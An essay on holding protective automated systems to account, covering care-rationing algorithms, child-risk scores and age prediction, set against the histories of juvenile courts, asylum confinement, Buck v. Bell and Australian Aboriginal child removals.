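# Audit, Appeal and Expiry: How Protective Automated Systems Are Held to Account

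## Protective automated systems and the ways to hold them to account

A protective automated system is software that makes or shapes decisions about people to protect their welfare or safety, or the safety of others at risk. In home care for older people, for example, an assessor might visit a woman of 84, ask how she washes, cooks and walks, and enter her answers on a tablet. A program turns the answers into a care level, which determines how many hours of help the government will pay for. Australia sorts older people into funding levels this way, using what the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes as a "rules-based algorithm". The program is meant to help her keep living at home and to give people with the same needs the same help. It also has power over her, because nobody will come to help her wash if it sets her level too low.

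Governments can check protective automated systems in several ways. In an individual case, an official can override the program's output, the agency can give the person affected notice and reasons, and that person can appeal. Beyond the individual case, a court or ombudsman can press for a change to the rule, an auditor can examine the whole system, and a legislature can set a date on which the system expires unless legislators vote to renew it.

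These checks matter even where a human signs the decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in 2024, defines an automated decision system as any technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a score, a recommendation or even a summary on an officer's screen is enough to qualify. A program that only applies a clear age limit from a regulation is not covered, because it does not take over any judgement.

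### Three kinds of protection

Some protective systems restrict a person for that person's own good. ChatGPT now estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18, and OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that such accounts get extra safeguards against sensitive content. Another example is a hospital program that flags patients as suicidal so that staff watch them more closely.

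Other systems restrict some people to protect others. Since August 2016, the child welfare office of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a score that estimates how likely a child is to come to harm within two years, according to the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page. An investigation intrudes on the parents but is supposed to benefit the child. Software that scans private messages for images of child abuse likewise burdens senders to protect children. Home-care software, by contrast, rations help.

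People tend to be too quick to call all of this paternalism. In the *Paternalism* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerald Dworkin proposes that an act is paternalistic towards someone if it interferes with her liberty or autonomy, she has not consented, and the only reason for it is the belief that it will do her good. Teenage restrictions on an actual teenager meet all three conditions, at least if the company is thinking only of the teenager and not also of its own legal exposure.

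An adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager loses access to adult material because OpenAI cannot sort ages perfectly, not because the company wants to protect her from it. Dworkin calls paternalism "impure" when it restricts more people than it protects, such as a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers to protect smokers. The adult is in roughly the same position as the manufacturers, since she is restricted to protect teenagers.

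The Allegheny score is not paternalistic towards parents, since the reason for intruding on them is possible harm to someone else. But it can lead to paternalism towards the child, who may want to be left at home. Dworkin notes that John Stuart Mill puts the burden of proof on whoever opposes interfering with a child, but on whoever interferes with an adult of sound mind.

Rationing mostly fails the test. Dworkin describes a father who distrusts one child's handling of money and leaves that child's share to a sibling to manage. The child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so Dworkin sees no interference with liberty. A woman who wanted ten hours of help and got six is in a similar position, unless the law entitles her to care according to need. Either way, the agency withholds the other four hours because its budget is limited and other people need help too. It cannot tell her that she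 is better off without those hours, whereas the designer of a filter for teenagers can tell them something similar.

### Rules, scores and detectors

The simplest systems follow fixed rules written by people. For example, two recent falls might add three points, and twenty points might make level 4. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2024), in *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law*, calls these systems knowledge-driven. The people who write the rules must decide in advance what a vague word will mean. Her example is a Belgian rule that lets migrants apply for a residence permit in "exceptional circumstances". Unlike an official, a program can't accept a circumstance that nobody thought to list.

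Data-driven systems take their weights from past records. A statistical method finds facts that accompanied an outcome, such as high care costs, and gives each one a weight. Nobody picks the weights by hand, and some of them can be absurd. Smuha describes an Idaho formula for disabled adults' care budgets that subtracted $8,095 for "other neurological impairment" and $5,715 for a high need of help with feeding. The likely cause was overlap among the inputs, since people who need help with feeding usually need other help too. When several facts occur together, the method can divide their effect between them in ways that leave individual weights making no sense.

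Many data-driven systems produce a risk score, a number that estimates the chance of an event. The score has no effect until an official acts on it or a designer sets a threshold that triggers some action. A detector goes further and gives a yes or no answer about a piece of content or a pattern of behaviour. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses the spam filter, an everyday detector, to illustrate a fully automatic decision, since it removes a message without a person looking at it. The decision is partly automated when a bank employee reads a computer's credit assessment and then decides on the loan.

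Scores and detectors make two kinds of error. A false positive flags someone wrongly, as when an investigator visits a safe family. A false negative misses someone in need, such as a child in danger who gets a low score or an older woman who is assigned less care than she needs.

How far anyone can trust a flag depends on the base rate, the share of the population that has the condition. Suppose children are in danger in 2 per cent of 10,000 homes. A tool that catches 90 per cent of the dangerous homes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe ones will flag 180 dangerous homes and 490 safe ones, so nearly three flags in four are wrong. At a base rate of 20 per cent, the same tool would flag 1,800 dangerous homes and 400 safe ones.

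Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. OpenAI states in *Building towards age prediction* that it will "default to the under-18 experience" when it is unsure of a user's age. This means fewer teenagers are treated as adults, but more adults lose access to the adult experience. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, these adults can regain access by proving their age to Persona, an outside firm, with an identity document or a selfie.

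### Accountability as a relation

"Accountability" can mean almost any good quality in an institution. The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens gives it a narrower sense in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, a person or body that can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. His *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue. The distinction matters for protective systems because a care agency can be conscientious and kind without having to answer to anyone.

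For home-care software, the actor would be the department that runs it. The forums could include parliament, a tribunal, the national audit office, a professional body for the assessors and a charity for older people. Bovens expects each type of forum to want different information and apply a different standard. For example, a court asks about legality, while an auditor may ask about cost. He also doubts that groups such as charities are full forums yet, since they often lack the power to judge or punish.

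An accountability relation fails in different ways depending on which part is missing. Without an identifiable actor, the assessor points to the software, the software firm to the department's specification, and the department to the statute. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and one way around it is to hold the whole organisation answerable, whoever inside it made the mistake. Without a forum, the department may post its rules on a website, but Bovens insists that transparency alone falls short of accountability, because nobody in particular has to examine what the department discloses.

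A forum needs information so that it doesn't have to take the department's word, and it must be able to ask questions rather than only listen. Someone must also be able to impose consequences, or the department is only supplying information. The consequences need not follow every time or come from the forum itself. An ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against government, can usually only expose problems and recommend changes, so parliament has to put pressure on the minister.

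All these gaps occur in practice. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) applies Bovens's model to 43 real disputes over AI systems, treating the people who challenged a system as the forum and the institution behind it as the actor. Institutions denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted the means of challenge, defended the algorithm, hid how it worked, or made tactical concessions and delayed. Sometimes the challengers won anyway, as when British students forced the government to withdraw an algorithm that had graded their A-levels. An institution can also lose formally and still avoid the consequences. The facial recognition company Clearview AI has not complied with European privacy fines, and it has no establishment or assets in the EU for regulators to reach. Pi and colleagues selected well-documented, high-impact disputes, so their cases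 show how institutions evade accountability but not how often.

### One decision through six checks

Mrs Novak, an invented applicant, fell twice in the spring. The assessor visits six weeks after the second fall. The form counts only falls in the past 28 days, so hers add nothing to her points. The assessor also mistakenly ticks that she can bathe alone. The program puts her at level 3, which gives her six hours of help a week. An experienced nurse would have put her at level 5, with ten hours.

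An override is the earliest chance to put this right. The assessor has seen the bruises and the walking frame and thinks level 3 looks low. If the law lets her, she can replace the output before it takes effect and record why. An override can correct for what she saw that the form left out, but not for her own mistake about the bath, which she does not know she made. It also leaves the 28-day rule in place for the next applicant. She may also let the output stand. Smuha lists reasons why officials do: speed targets, too little knowledge of the system to dispute its output, and deference to its apparent mathematical authority. In Bovens's terms, an override is a form of control but not accountability, because the department does not explain itself to anyone.

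Suppose the assessor moves on to her next visit, and Mrs Novak then receives a letter stating her level, the part software played, the facts it used and how to object. Canada's directive requires both notice before the decision that a system will be involved and a meaningful explanation afterwards. If the letter includes the words "bathes without help", Mrs Novak can see that they are false, although the letter alone doesn't correct them. If it lists only her level and her hours, she can dispute only the result. Even a good letter will not show her a fault that appears only when someone compares thousands of cases.

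When she appeals, a merits reviewer decides the case afresh, strikes out the mistake about the bath and substitutes level 4. But if the 28-day rule is part of the law, the reviewer must apply it to her falls too and can't go beyond level 4. In a judicial review, a court decides whether the decision was lawful, and it might find that the statute never allowed a 28-day limit. An appeal can catch wrong facts and a bad fit between the rule and the person, but it doesn't help people who never appeal. While a parent under a needless investigation has every reason to complain, a small child whom the score missed can't.

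Suppose 40,000 people have now gone through the system. The 28-day rule has put 2,600 of them one level too low, and 70 have appealed. A systemic remedy changes the rule to count falls over a year, reruns the old assessments and raises the level of everyone affected, including Mrs Novak. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) calls for remedies of this kind, which "fix both outcomes and rules". Such a remedy can correct any error that comes from a shared cause, but only if someone notices that the 70 appeals have the same cause and the records are good enough to find the other 2,530 people. It doesn't correct isolated slips, like the tick about the bath.

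An audit can start without a complaint. The auditor draws 400 cases at random and has nurses assess the same people without seeing the program's results. The comparison shows that the program rates the needs of people with early dementia too low, because these people tell the assessor that they manage perfectly well. An audit can catch errors like this even when, as here, none of the people affected has appealed. It can also show that the program does better than the assessors it replaced. Auditors need access to the software, so Canada's directive reserves the government's right to examine and test programs it licenses from private firms, and to bring in outsiders to do so. An audit's findings describe the version tested, and someone else has to act on them before anyone's hours are restored.

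The last mechanism is expiry. Suppose the statute that lets software set care levels ends after five years unless parliament renews it. Before then, the minister has to make the case for it again before a forum. A sunset clause can stop a system that works as its designers intended but that parliament would no longer choose. It doesn't help Mrs Novak in the first year or show parliament which rule is at fault. In a rationing system, a lapse will also leave new applicants waiting for help unless the law says who sets care levels once the software stops. Canada's directive has a softer provision, a review every two years, and it stays in force if the review is late.

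## The historical record of benevolent administration: courts, asylums and protection boards

Mrs Novak's six checks are all based on the idea that a government owes people some procedure when it decides what is good for them. For much of the twentieth century, officials in the United States and Australia assumed they owed no such procedure to children, psychiatric patients and Aboriginal families. Lawyers call the idea behind this parens patriae, Latin for "parent of the country", which means that the state may act as a parent to people who cannot protect themselves. American lawyers borrowed the phrase from the chancery courts, which looked after the property and person of children. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote of a "general guardian of all infants, idiots, and lunatics".

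### How a parent's power displaced procedure

The U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Gault* (1967) traces how American reformers used that power to justify courts without the ordinary safeguards. An adult has a right to liberty, so the state must follow strict procedure before taking it away. The reformers reasoned that a child has a right only to custody, not to liberty, because his parents can already make him stay at home and go to school. If his parents fail to look after him, the state provides the custody he was entitled to. On this reasoning, the state takes nothing from him, so the case is civil and the rules that protect a criminal defendant do not apply.

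The reformers also thought procedure did harm. They wanted a judge to talk to a boy as a father would, find out what had gone wrong and prescribe a treatment. They feared that strict rules of evidence might keep useful facts from the judge, that a lawyer's objections would spoil the informality, and that a criminal charge would stigmatize the child.

This reasoning has a gap, whether or not benevolence is a good justification. The state may step in only if the child really is delinquent, which the hearing is supposed to establish. If the boy did nothing wrong, his parents have not failed him and state custody is simply a loss.

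### The juvenile court, 1899 to 1967

Illinois adopted a juvenile court statute in 1899, and every other state eventually followed. The reformers behind the movement were appalled that courts could give children long prison sentences and that jails mixed them with hardened criminals.

In June 1964 the sheriff of Gila County, Arizona, picked up Gerald Gault, who was 15, after a neighbour complained of a lewd telephone call. His parents were at work, and nobody left word for them. A probation officer named Flagg, who also ran the detention home, filed a petition stating only that the boy was delinquent and needed the court's protection. The family did not see it until August. Nobody transcribed the two hearings, and the neighbour attended neither. Gerald's mother asked for her to come and identify which of two boys had done the talking, but the judge said this wasn't necessary. The judge later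 remembered Gerald admitting to some of the remarks at the second hearing. Flagg remembered no such admission, and the parents remembered Gerald saying he had only dialled the number.

The judge sent Gerald to the State Industrial School for up to six years, until he turned 21 or the authorities released him. An adult who used the same language faced a fine of $5 to $50 or at most two months in jail. Arizona allowed no appeal in juvenile cases, so his parents had to petition for habeas corpus, which makes the state justify holding someone. They lost twice in Arizona before they won in the U.S. Supreme Court.

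About 601,000 children came before juvenile courts in 1965, roughly 2 per cent of Americans aged 10 to 17. Judges were supposed to diagnose these children, but only 213 of the country's 2,987 juvenile judges did the job full time, about a quarter had no law school training, and between 80 and 90 per cent had no psychologist or psychiatrist to consult.

New York, where most children already had lawyers, gives some idea of what a lawyer and a proper hearing could change. In the 1965–66 fiscal year, judges there dismissed 2,242 of 10,755 boys' cases (about 21%) and 306 of 1,051 girls' cases (about 29%) because nobody had proved the charge. A dismissal doesn't mean that the child was innocent, and without a matching figure from a state where children had no lawyers, it is hard to tell how many of the dismissals were due to lawyers. Still, it seems unlikely that accusations in Arizona were so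 much more accurate than New York's that they didn't need testing.

The Supreme Court ruled for Gerald in May 1967, 68 years after the Illinois statute. Children who faced confinement would now get written notice of the specific charges in time to prepare, a lawyer (at public expense if necessary), the right to stay silent, and the chance to cross-examine sworn witnesses. The justices did not decide whether a state must allow an appeal or keep a transcript, and they did not address the stage at which a judge chooses what to do with a delinquent child. A family could still give up the lawyer if it knew about the right and meant to give it up, so much would depend on how a judge put the question to a frightened parent.

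### Kenneth Donaldson's fifteen years

Kenneth Donaldson's father thought that his son suffered from delusions. In January 1957, after hearings, a county judge committed Donaldson to the Florida State Hospital for "care, maintenance, and treatment". He stayed for nearly 15 years.

For most of Donaldson's confinement, his release depended on the hospital's superintendent, J. B. O'Connor. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), staff could release a patient who was not dangerous to himself or others, even if he was still ill, but O'Connor would not let them release Donaldson. In 1963 a halfway house offered to take him, with a supporting letter from a reputable clinic. O'Connor replied that Donaldson, then 55, could be released only to his parents, who were too old and infirm to take responsibility for him. This rule was apparently O'Connor's own, and he never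 told the parents about the offer. Between 1964 and 1968 an old college friend offered four times to look after Donaldson, and O'Connor refused each time. O'Connor testified at the trial that he had thought Donaldson could not adjust to life outside, but he could not recall the basis for that belief.

For long periods Donaldson lived in a room with 60 patients, many of them under criminal commitment. O'Connor called this "milieu therapy". There was no evidence that Donaldson had ever been suicidal or dangerous to others, and he had earned his own living for about 14 years before his commitment.

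Donaldson had no regular review by anyone outside the hospital. Florida's commitment statute gave a patient who was still legally incompetent no way to win release in court by showing that he was no longer dangerous. Donaldson petitioned the Florida courts many times anyway, and lost. In a concurring opinion, Chief Justice Warren Burger thought the staff could fairly treat each defeat as a judge's approval for keeping him, which means that repeated failed appeals can end up protecting the officials they challenge.

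Donaldson was released with the staff's support within months of O'Connor's retirement. He found a responsible job in hotel administration almost immediately.

In O'Connor v. Donaldson (1975), the US Supreme Court held that a state may not simply keep a harmless person in custody if he can live safely outside, alone or with the help of willing family or friends. The justices did not decide whether a state may confine a harmless person in order to treat him. A jury had awarded Donaldson $38,500, but the justices told a lower court to reconsider whether O'Connor was immune from damages. The case doesn't establish how many other patients were in Donaldson's position. He had first sued on behalf of everyone in his department of the hospital, but the District Court refused to let the suit proceed as a class action.

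### A hearing that did not protect Carrie Buck

A formal hearing and an appeal to independent judges might not have been enough to protect people like Gault and Donaldson, since Carrie Buck had both and was still sterilized.

In 1924 Virginia let the heads of certain state institutions sterilise patients with supposedly hereditary insanity or "imbecility". The statute's declared aims were the health of the patient and the welfare of society. The legislators reasoned that patients who could not have children could safely leave the institution and support themselves.

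The superintendent of Buck's institution, the State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble Minded, had to petition its board of directors and swear to his facts and reasons. Buck and her guardian were entitled to notice, and she could attend the hearing. The board had to put all the evidence in writing. Buck could appeal to a county court, which could hear new evidence, and then to the state's highest court. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "the rights of the patient are most carefully considered". He had a point about procedure, since Virginia gave Buck far more of it than Arizona gave Gerald Gault 40 years later.

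The problem was the premise, declared by Virginia's legislators, that heredity plays an important part in insanity and imbecility. The state court had also found that Buck would probably have "socially inadequate offspring". Holmes wrote that the justices could not say as a matter of law that these grounds did not exist, and that if they did, they justified the operation. He added, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." Only Justice Pierce Butler dissented.

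A hearing can establish whether a rule applies to someone, but it helps much less when the rule itself is wrong and the judges won't examine its basis. Mrs Novak's merits reviewer faced the same limit with the 28-day rule on falls.

The careful procedure may have helped sterilisation to spread. According to Teaching American History's introduction to *Buck v. Bell*, a lawyer had drafted the Virginia law to improve its chances in court, and other states often adopted its language. Thirty-one states eventually ran programmes. Doctors sterilised almost 70,000 people nationwide, about 20,000 of them in California. North Carolina did not stop until 1977, half a century after the ruling. Later decisions have "all but expressly abrogated" the case, according to the encyclopedia entry *Buck v. Bell*, but they have not expressly overruled it.

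### The Aboriginal protection boards

Legislators in New South Wales took away a hearing that was working, according to *Bringing them Home* (1997), the Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission's report of Australia's national inquiry into the removal of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children from their families.

The state set up an Aborigines Protection Board in 1883 to manage reserves and control the lives of an estimated 9,000 people. From 1909 the Board could take custody of a child if a court found the child neglected. The Colonial Secretary, a government minister, complained that this made the Board's task impossible, because neglect was very hard to prove if a child was decently dressed and apparently looked after. The court was arguably doing its job, but the government saw it as an obstacle.

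The New South Wales Parliament's *Aborigines Protection Amending Act* (1915) let the Board take any Aboriginal child without a court hearing if, "after due inquiry", it was satisfied that this served the child's "moral or physical welfare". In practice, a station manager or a policeman could order a removal. The official form had a space for the reason, and some managers wrote "For being Aboriginal".

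The Board no longer had to prove neglect to a judge before it acted. Parents could appeal to a court afterwards, but they had to start the case themselves. During the debate, one member of Parliament asked who would listen to a poor Aboriginal woman in court. Most parents were unlikely to know of the right to appeal or to find anyone to help them use it. Many left the stations instead, to keep their children out of the Board's reach.

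Other Australian governments gave officials similar powers over Indigenous children, while non-Indigenous children in the same years had to go through the courts. The Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission lists the main ones:

| Jurisdiction | Years | Who could act without a prior court hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Queensland | 1897–1939 | The minister, who could move families to reserves and between them |
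| Queensland | 1939–1965 | The Director of Native Affairs, as guardian of every Aboriginal minor |
| Western Australia | 1905–1954 | The minister and the Chief Protector, and from 1909 local police protectors and justices of the peace for some children under eight |
| Northern Territory | 1911–1957 | The Chief Protector, if he thought it "necessary or desirable" |
| Northern Territory | 1957–1964 | The Director of Welfare, subject to appeal |
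| South Australia | 1911–1923 | Local protectors with the powers of a guardian |
| New South Wales | 1915–1940 | The Protection Board, subject to appeal |

These powers had critics even at the time. In 1910 Thomas Clode, a police inspector and sub-protector in South Australia, told his superiors that the children in his district were "well looked after by their Mothers". He called the plan to remove them very cruel. The state's Protector of Aborigines answered that officials should take such children "for their own protection and proper up-bringing".

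The New South Wales Board also judged complaints against its own staff. In 1937 it looked into allegations of extreme cruelty by the manager of its boys' home at Kinchela, then transferred him to Cumeragunja station. His conduct there led families to leave and settle across the river in Victoria.

New South Wales brought the court hearing back in 1940, but it gave families limited protection. The Children's Courts sat far from most Aboriginal communities, and parents had no legal help. The legal definition of neglect included destitution, so a family could lose a child for being poor. Officials could also avoid the hearing by persuading a parent to sign a consent. The state abolished the Board in 1969, 86 years after setting it up. At that point, more than a thousand children were still in institutions or living with other families.

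Nobody has an exact count of the removals, because many records are lost and others don't show that a child was Aboriginal. From incomplete files, the historian Peter Read counted 5,625 children removed in New South Wales between 1883 and 1969. Nationally, the Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission concluded that officials removed between one in ten and one in three Indigenous children from about 1910 to 1970. The range is wide because it rests partly on surveys with different results. In a 1970s survey in Bourke, a third of adults reported long separations from their families in childhood. In a 1994 national survey, the figure was 10 per cent of people aged 25 and over, but many of those removed earliest had died by then.

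An article in the Australian magazine Quadrant attacks the inquiry's charge of genocide and calls such accusations "an academic obsession". That dispute doesn't affect the account of who could remove a child and on what grounds, which anyone can check against the statutes.

### What protection achieved

The founders of these institutions were often replacing something worse. Chief Justice Burger of the U.S. Supreme Court noted that until well into the nineteenth century, most of the mentally ill people in the states' charge lived in poorhouses, almshouses or jails. The early asylums were meant mainly to confine people more humanely. The juvenile courts treated children separately from adults, and a national crime commission reported in 1967 that in many cities the juvenile system had more skilled staff and better facilities than the adult one.

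In Gerald Gault's case, the U.S. Supreme Court did not think that giving children lawyers and notice of the charges would put the benefits of juvenile courts at risk. Judges could still be kind, and states could still keep records confidential. The Court cited a report that juvenile judges in Los Angeles, Tucson and Wisconsin Rapids applied the ordinary rules of evidence and were satisfied with how their courts worked. It also cited the sociologists Wheeler and Cottrell, who argued that a child who meets a relaxed, fatherly court and then gets a stern punishment may feel tricked and resist any help that follows.

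The justices' evidence that the old courts had failed to reform children was weaker. They were struck that 61 per cent of a sample of children referred to the juvenile court in Washington, DC, had been there before. But such samples overrepresent children who keep offending, because those children are referred more often. If 100 children came to court and 25 of them each came back four times, half of the 200 referrals would involve a child who had been there before, even though three-quarters of the children never returned. A fair test would follow children from their first hearing and compare them with similar children whom the court had not dealt with.

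A rough comparison is possible for the Australian removals. Some people told the inquiry that their adoptive families had loved them or that they had received a good education, although all of them wished they had not had to make the sacrifices they did. The Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission also used the 1994 survey to compare adults taken from their families as children with those who were not. About 95 per cent of both groups had no qualification beyond school, and about 31 per cent of those removed had work, against 34 per cent of the others. Those removed were twice as likely to have been arrested more than once in the previous five years (22 per cent against 11), and 29 per cent of them rated their health as fair or poor, against 15 per cent of the others.

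Officials did not choose children at random, and some may have come from families in worse trouble, so removal may not explain all of the differences in arrests and health. The inquiry also acknowledged that it could not test its witnesses' evidence as thoroughly as a court would. But officials had promised education and useful work, and the survey shows no advantage for the removed children in either.

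The case against tighter rules is stronger in psychiatry. Many people with a severe mental illness deny that they are ill and refuse treatment. Burger warned that some of them "will suffer real harm to themselves" without sheltered care. If the state cannot legally act until such a person is dangerous or unable to survive alone, they may become much worse before anyone can step in. If the asylum has closed and nothing has replaced it, they may end up in a cell. Anne Parsons's book *From Asylum to Prison*, reviewed by Heffernan and Tani in *The "New Asylums"—and the Old*, connects the emptying of psychiatric hospitals with the growth of American imprisonment after 1945.

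In 1972 the historian David Rothman published an article about prisons, asylums and other "decaying institutions", believing that community programmes would replace them. In The American Prospect (1991), he called that prediction "only partially correct".

I doubt Donaldson's victory in particular deserves much of the blame. The ruling covers only people who can live safely outside an institution, and a halfway house was willing to take him as early as 1963. Where patients went without care, a shortage of halfway houses may have mattered as much as the legal test.

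### Conscience, convenience and the choice of cases

Rothman's *Conscience and Convenience* (1980) describes how Progressive reformers, around the start of the twentieth century, replaced fixed rules with official discretion so that each offender or patient could be treated as an individual. As Kirkus Reviews summarises the book's argument, the reformers introduced the juvenile court and similar institutions for reasons of conscience, but these lasted because they were convenient to one group or another.

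In any one year in the 1920s, the New South Wales Board had 300 to 400 Aboriginal girls apprenticed to white homes, about 1.5 per cent of the state's domestic workforce. Holmes observed that sterilising patients and sending them home would open the asylum to others. Parents, patients and children suffered the consequences of such decisions and had little say in them.

Other scholars have criticized Rothman. In *Penal Reform and Progressive Ideology*, Binder (1981) complained that his account of the reformers' ideas was too thin to show what was distinctively Progressive about them. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books noted that he left out the freed slaves of Reconstruction, whom the reviewer considered the first subjects of this kind of experiment. Gerald Grob, the other leading historian of the American asylum, reached contrasting conclusions, according to the review essay *Mental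 Health Policy in Modern America*.

In all four cases, the people who claimed that someone needed protection also held that person or helped to decide the matter. Flagg petitioned the court and ran the detention home. O'Connor judged whether his own patient could leave, and Buck's superintendent petitioned his own board. The New South Wales Board decided which children it should have. Outsiders could sometimes intervene, but they came late, accepted the official premise or were out of reach.

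These cases are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often protective institutions fail or which practices make a scandal more likely. Suppose that historians examine ten scandals and find that eight of the institutions held no proper hearings. If eight in ten of all protective institutions, including the ones that did no harm, also held no proper hearings, then a missing hearing did not make a scandal any more likely. To check this, historians would also have to count the institutions without scandals, such as the children's homes and hospitals that nobody ever sued. The list of scandals may also be incomplete, since a failure becomes a scandal only if records survive and somebody looks.

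Comparing one practice before and after a change partly avoids this problem. In New South Wales, court hearings without lawyers did little to stop the removals after 1940. In the 1970s Aboriginal legal services began to represent families, and the Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission reports an immediate decline in the number of children removed. The lawyers may not account for the whole decline, because a new federal government had adopted a policy of Aboriginal self-determination in 1972, and in Victoria an Aboriginal child care agency had started to offer alternatives to removal.

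## Should a protective purpose excuse a system from checks?

The reformers who founded the juvenile court argued openly that a fatherly judge needed fewer rules than an ordinary one. Hardly anyone who runs a protective system today would make that argument about software that scores families or rations care. But such software can still end up with weaker checks than a system that collects taxes or issues fines, because of how officials and the public think about help.

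### How good intentions weaken checks

People usually get notice of the charge and a hearing when they face a punishment, but may get neither when they receive a service. An agency that classes its decision as help therefore has less to prove, no matter how much the person loses.

The writer C. S. Lewis saw this danger in plans to treat criminals as patients. In *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment*, he imagines the state taking an offender from home and friends for a compulsory cure, and asks "who cares whether this is called punishment or not?" The new name also matters in practice, because a judge can fix the length of a prison sentence in advance, but a cure ends only when the people in charge decide it has worked. Kenneth Donaldson was confined in a Florida hospital for nearly 15 years on roughly those terms.

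A 1995 French law on security cameras in public streets used the word "vidéosurveillance". In 2011 legislators replaced it with "vidéoprotection" in every statute and regulation, and a senator explained that the government wanted to stress the technology's protective character. Terminology "n'est pas neutre" (is not neutral), according to the Comité d’évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (2025), the official evaluation of a trial that added AI to such cameras. The committee kept "vidéoprotection" because it was the legal term, but avoided "augmented camera", which could suggest progress, and "intelligent video", which it considered commentary.

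The new word didn't change what the cameras recorded, and the French parliament still put tight limits on the AI trial, so the renaming is poor evidence that a kinder name removes safeguards. The name probably matters more in debate, because a politician can oppose "surveillance" more comfortably than "protection".

Checks also weaken when officials assume that the person has no interest opposed to theirs, and so nobody to argue against. The care agency that helps Mrs Novak also has a budget, and six hours of care a week cost it less than ten. Even with unlimited money, it could disagree with her about what is good for her. She might prefer to bathe alone and risk a fall, while the assessor, who would have to explain a broken hip, might not accept that risk.

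When someone does object, officials may treat the objection as a symptom. In psychiatry, where denial is common among people who are ill, a healthy patient's denial can seem to confirm the diagnosis. Suppose a hospital holds 100 patients, 80 ill and 20 healthy. If 60 per cent of the ill patients and all of the healthy ones deny being ill, there will be 68 denials, of which 20 are correct. A patient's denial should then raise the staff's estimate of the chance that they have made a mistake from 20 per cent to 29 per cent. That is a reason to re-examine the patient, though not proof that the patient is well.

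Outside psychiatry, people may take an objection to a protective system as indifference to victims. A man who doesn't want software to scan his private messages for images of child abuse may simply want privacy, or have good reason to fear false positives. But to object publicly, he first has to explain that he doesn't side with the abusers. Many people in his position will keep quiet, and legislators may take their silence for consent.

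Finally, the two kinds of error attract different amounts of attention. The child-risk tool in the earlier example missed 20 dangerous homes and wrongly flagged 490 safe ones. If a child dies in one of the 20, newspapers report the death and a minister orders an inquiry. The 490 families each have a frightening few weeks, but few people outside the family hear about it. An official who wants to avoid another inquiry therefore has a reason to lower the threshold for flagging a family, and few of the extra families flagged will learn why an investigator came.

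A rationing system can face the opposite pressure. Overspending appears in the agency's accounts, but there may be no record of an older woman who goes unwashed because her care level was set too low. In both cases officials hear most about the errors that cause them trouble, which are not always the more harmful ones.

### Why kind power needs checking

The classic argument against paternalism concerns knowledge. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." His strongest reason was that when the public interferes in someone's private life, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". People voting on duties to others at least judge their own interests, but when they vote on how someone else should live,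 they have to guess at that person's interests, and many don't consider them at all.

Mill allowed some protection. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that an official knows to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, the official may seize him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the official should warn him and let him choose, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think. Predictions about people are rarely as certain as the danger in the first case. A hospital that flags a patient as suicidal would therefore usually have to rely on Mill's exception for people who can't reflect, and somebody would have to show that it applied to that patient.

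Mill's exceptions were much too wide in one respect. He excluded whole societies he considered backward, as well as children, and accepted despotism over "barbarians" so long as the aim was their improvement and the means achieved it. The New South Wales Protection Board could have used the same argument to justify its powers. A principle that protects only competent adults gives little protection to people whom officials can declare incompetent, so someone outside the agency needs to check that declaration.

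Mill's harm principle doesn't settle the case of a child-risk score, since the state may act to prevent harm to a child. But Mill also wrote that the state must keep "a vigilant control" over any power it allows one person to have over another. He was thinking of husbands and fathers, but the argument applies at least as well to a caseworker who uses a risk score, whether or not her interference is paternalistic.

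Mill worried about what interfering people know, but others have worried more that their good intentions make everyone else less watchful. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the US Supreme Court allowed evidence that federal agents had gathered against a Seattle bootlegger by tapping telephones without a warrant. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that free people are naturally alert to a ruler with evil aims, so the greater danger comes from "men of zeal, well-meaning but without understanding". If he was right, a protective system needs more formal checks than an openly hostile one, because fewer people will be watching it informally.

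Lewis thought good intentions could also make power harsher. A robber baron may tire or have enough, he wrote, but "those who torment us for our own good will torment us without end", because their consciences approve. This is a guess about human nature, and the historical record is mixed. O'Connor repeatedly refused offers to take Donaldson in. But Thomas Clode, the South Australian police inspector, also held a protective office, and his conscience led him to speak out against removing Aboriginal children. Someone who wants to do good has a reason, which a robber lacks, to respond to evidence of harm.

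Lewis is more convincing about who can criticise a punishment. Anyone may argue that a sentence is more than an offender deserves, and he recalled that eighteenth-century English juries refused to convict when punishments shocked them. But if the only question is whether a treatment works, only experts in the treatment can object. Risk scores can create a similar problem. A mother may think it unfair for a program to count her own childhood in foster care against her. A statistician might reply that this fact improves the program's predictions, but that does not settle whether using it is fair.

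He proposed a return to punishing people according to what they deserve, which doesn't help with home care. Nobody deserves six hours of help rather than ten in the way a thief might deserve one year rather than five. A care agency needs a different limit, such as a legal entitlement that the applicant can understand and enforce.

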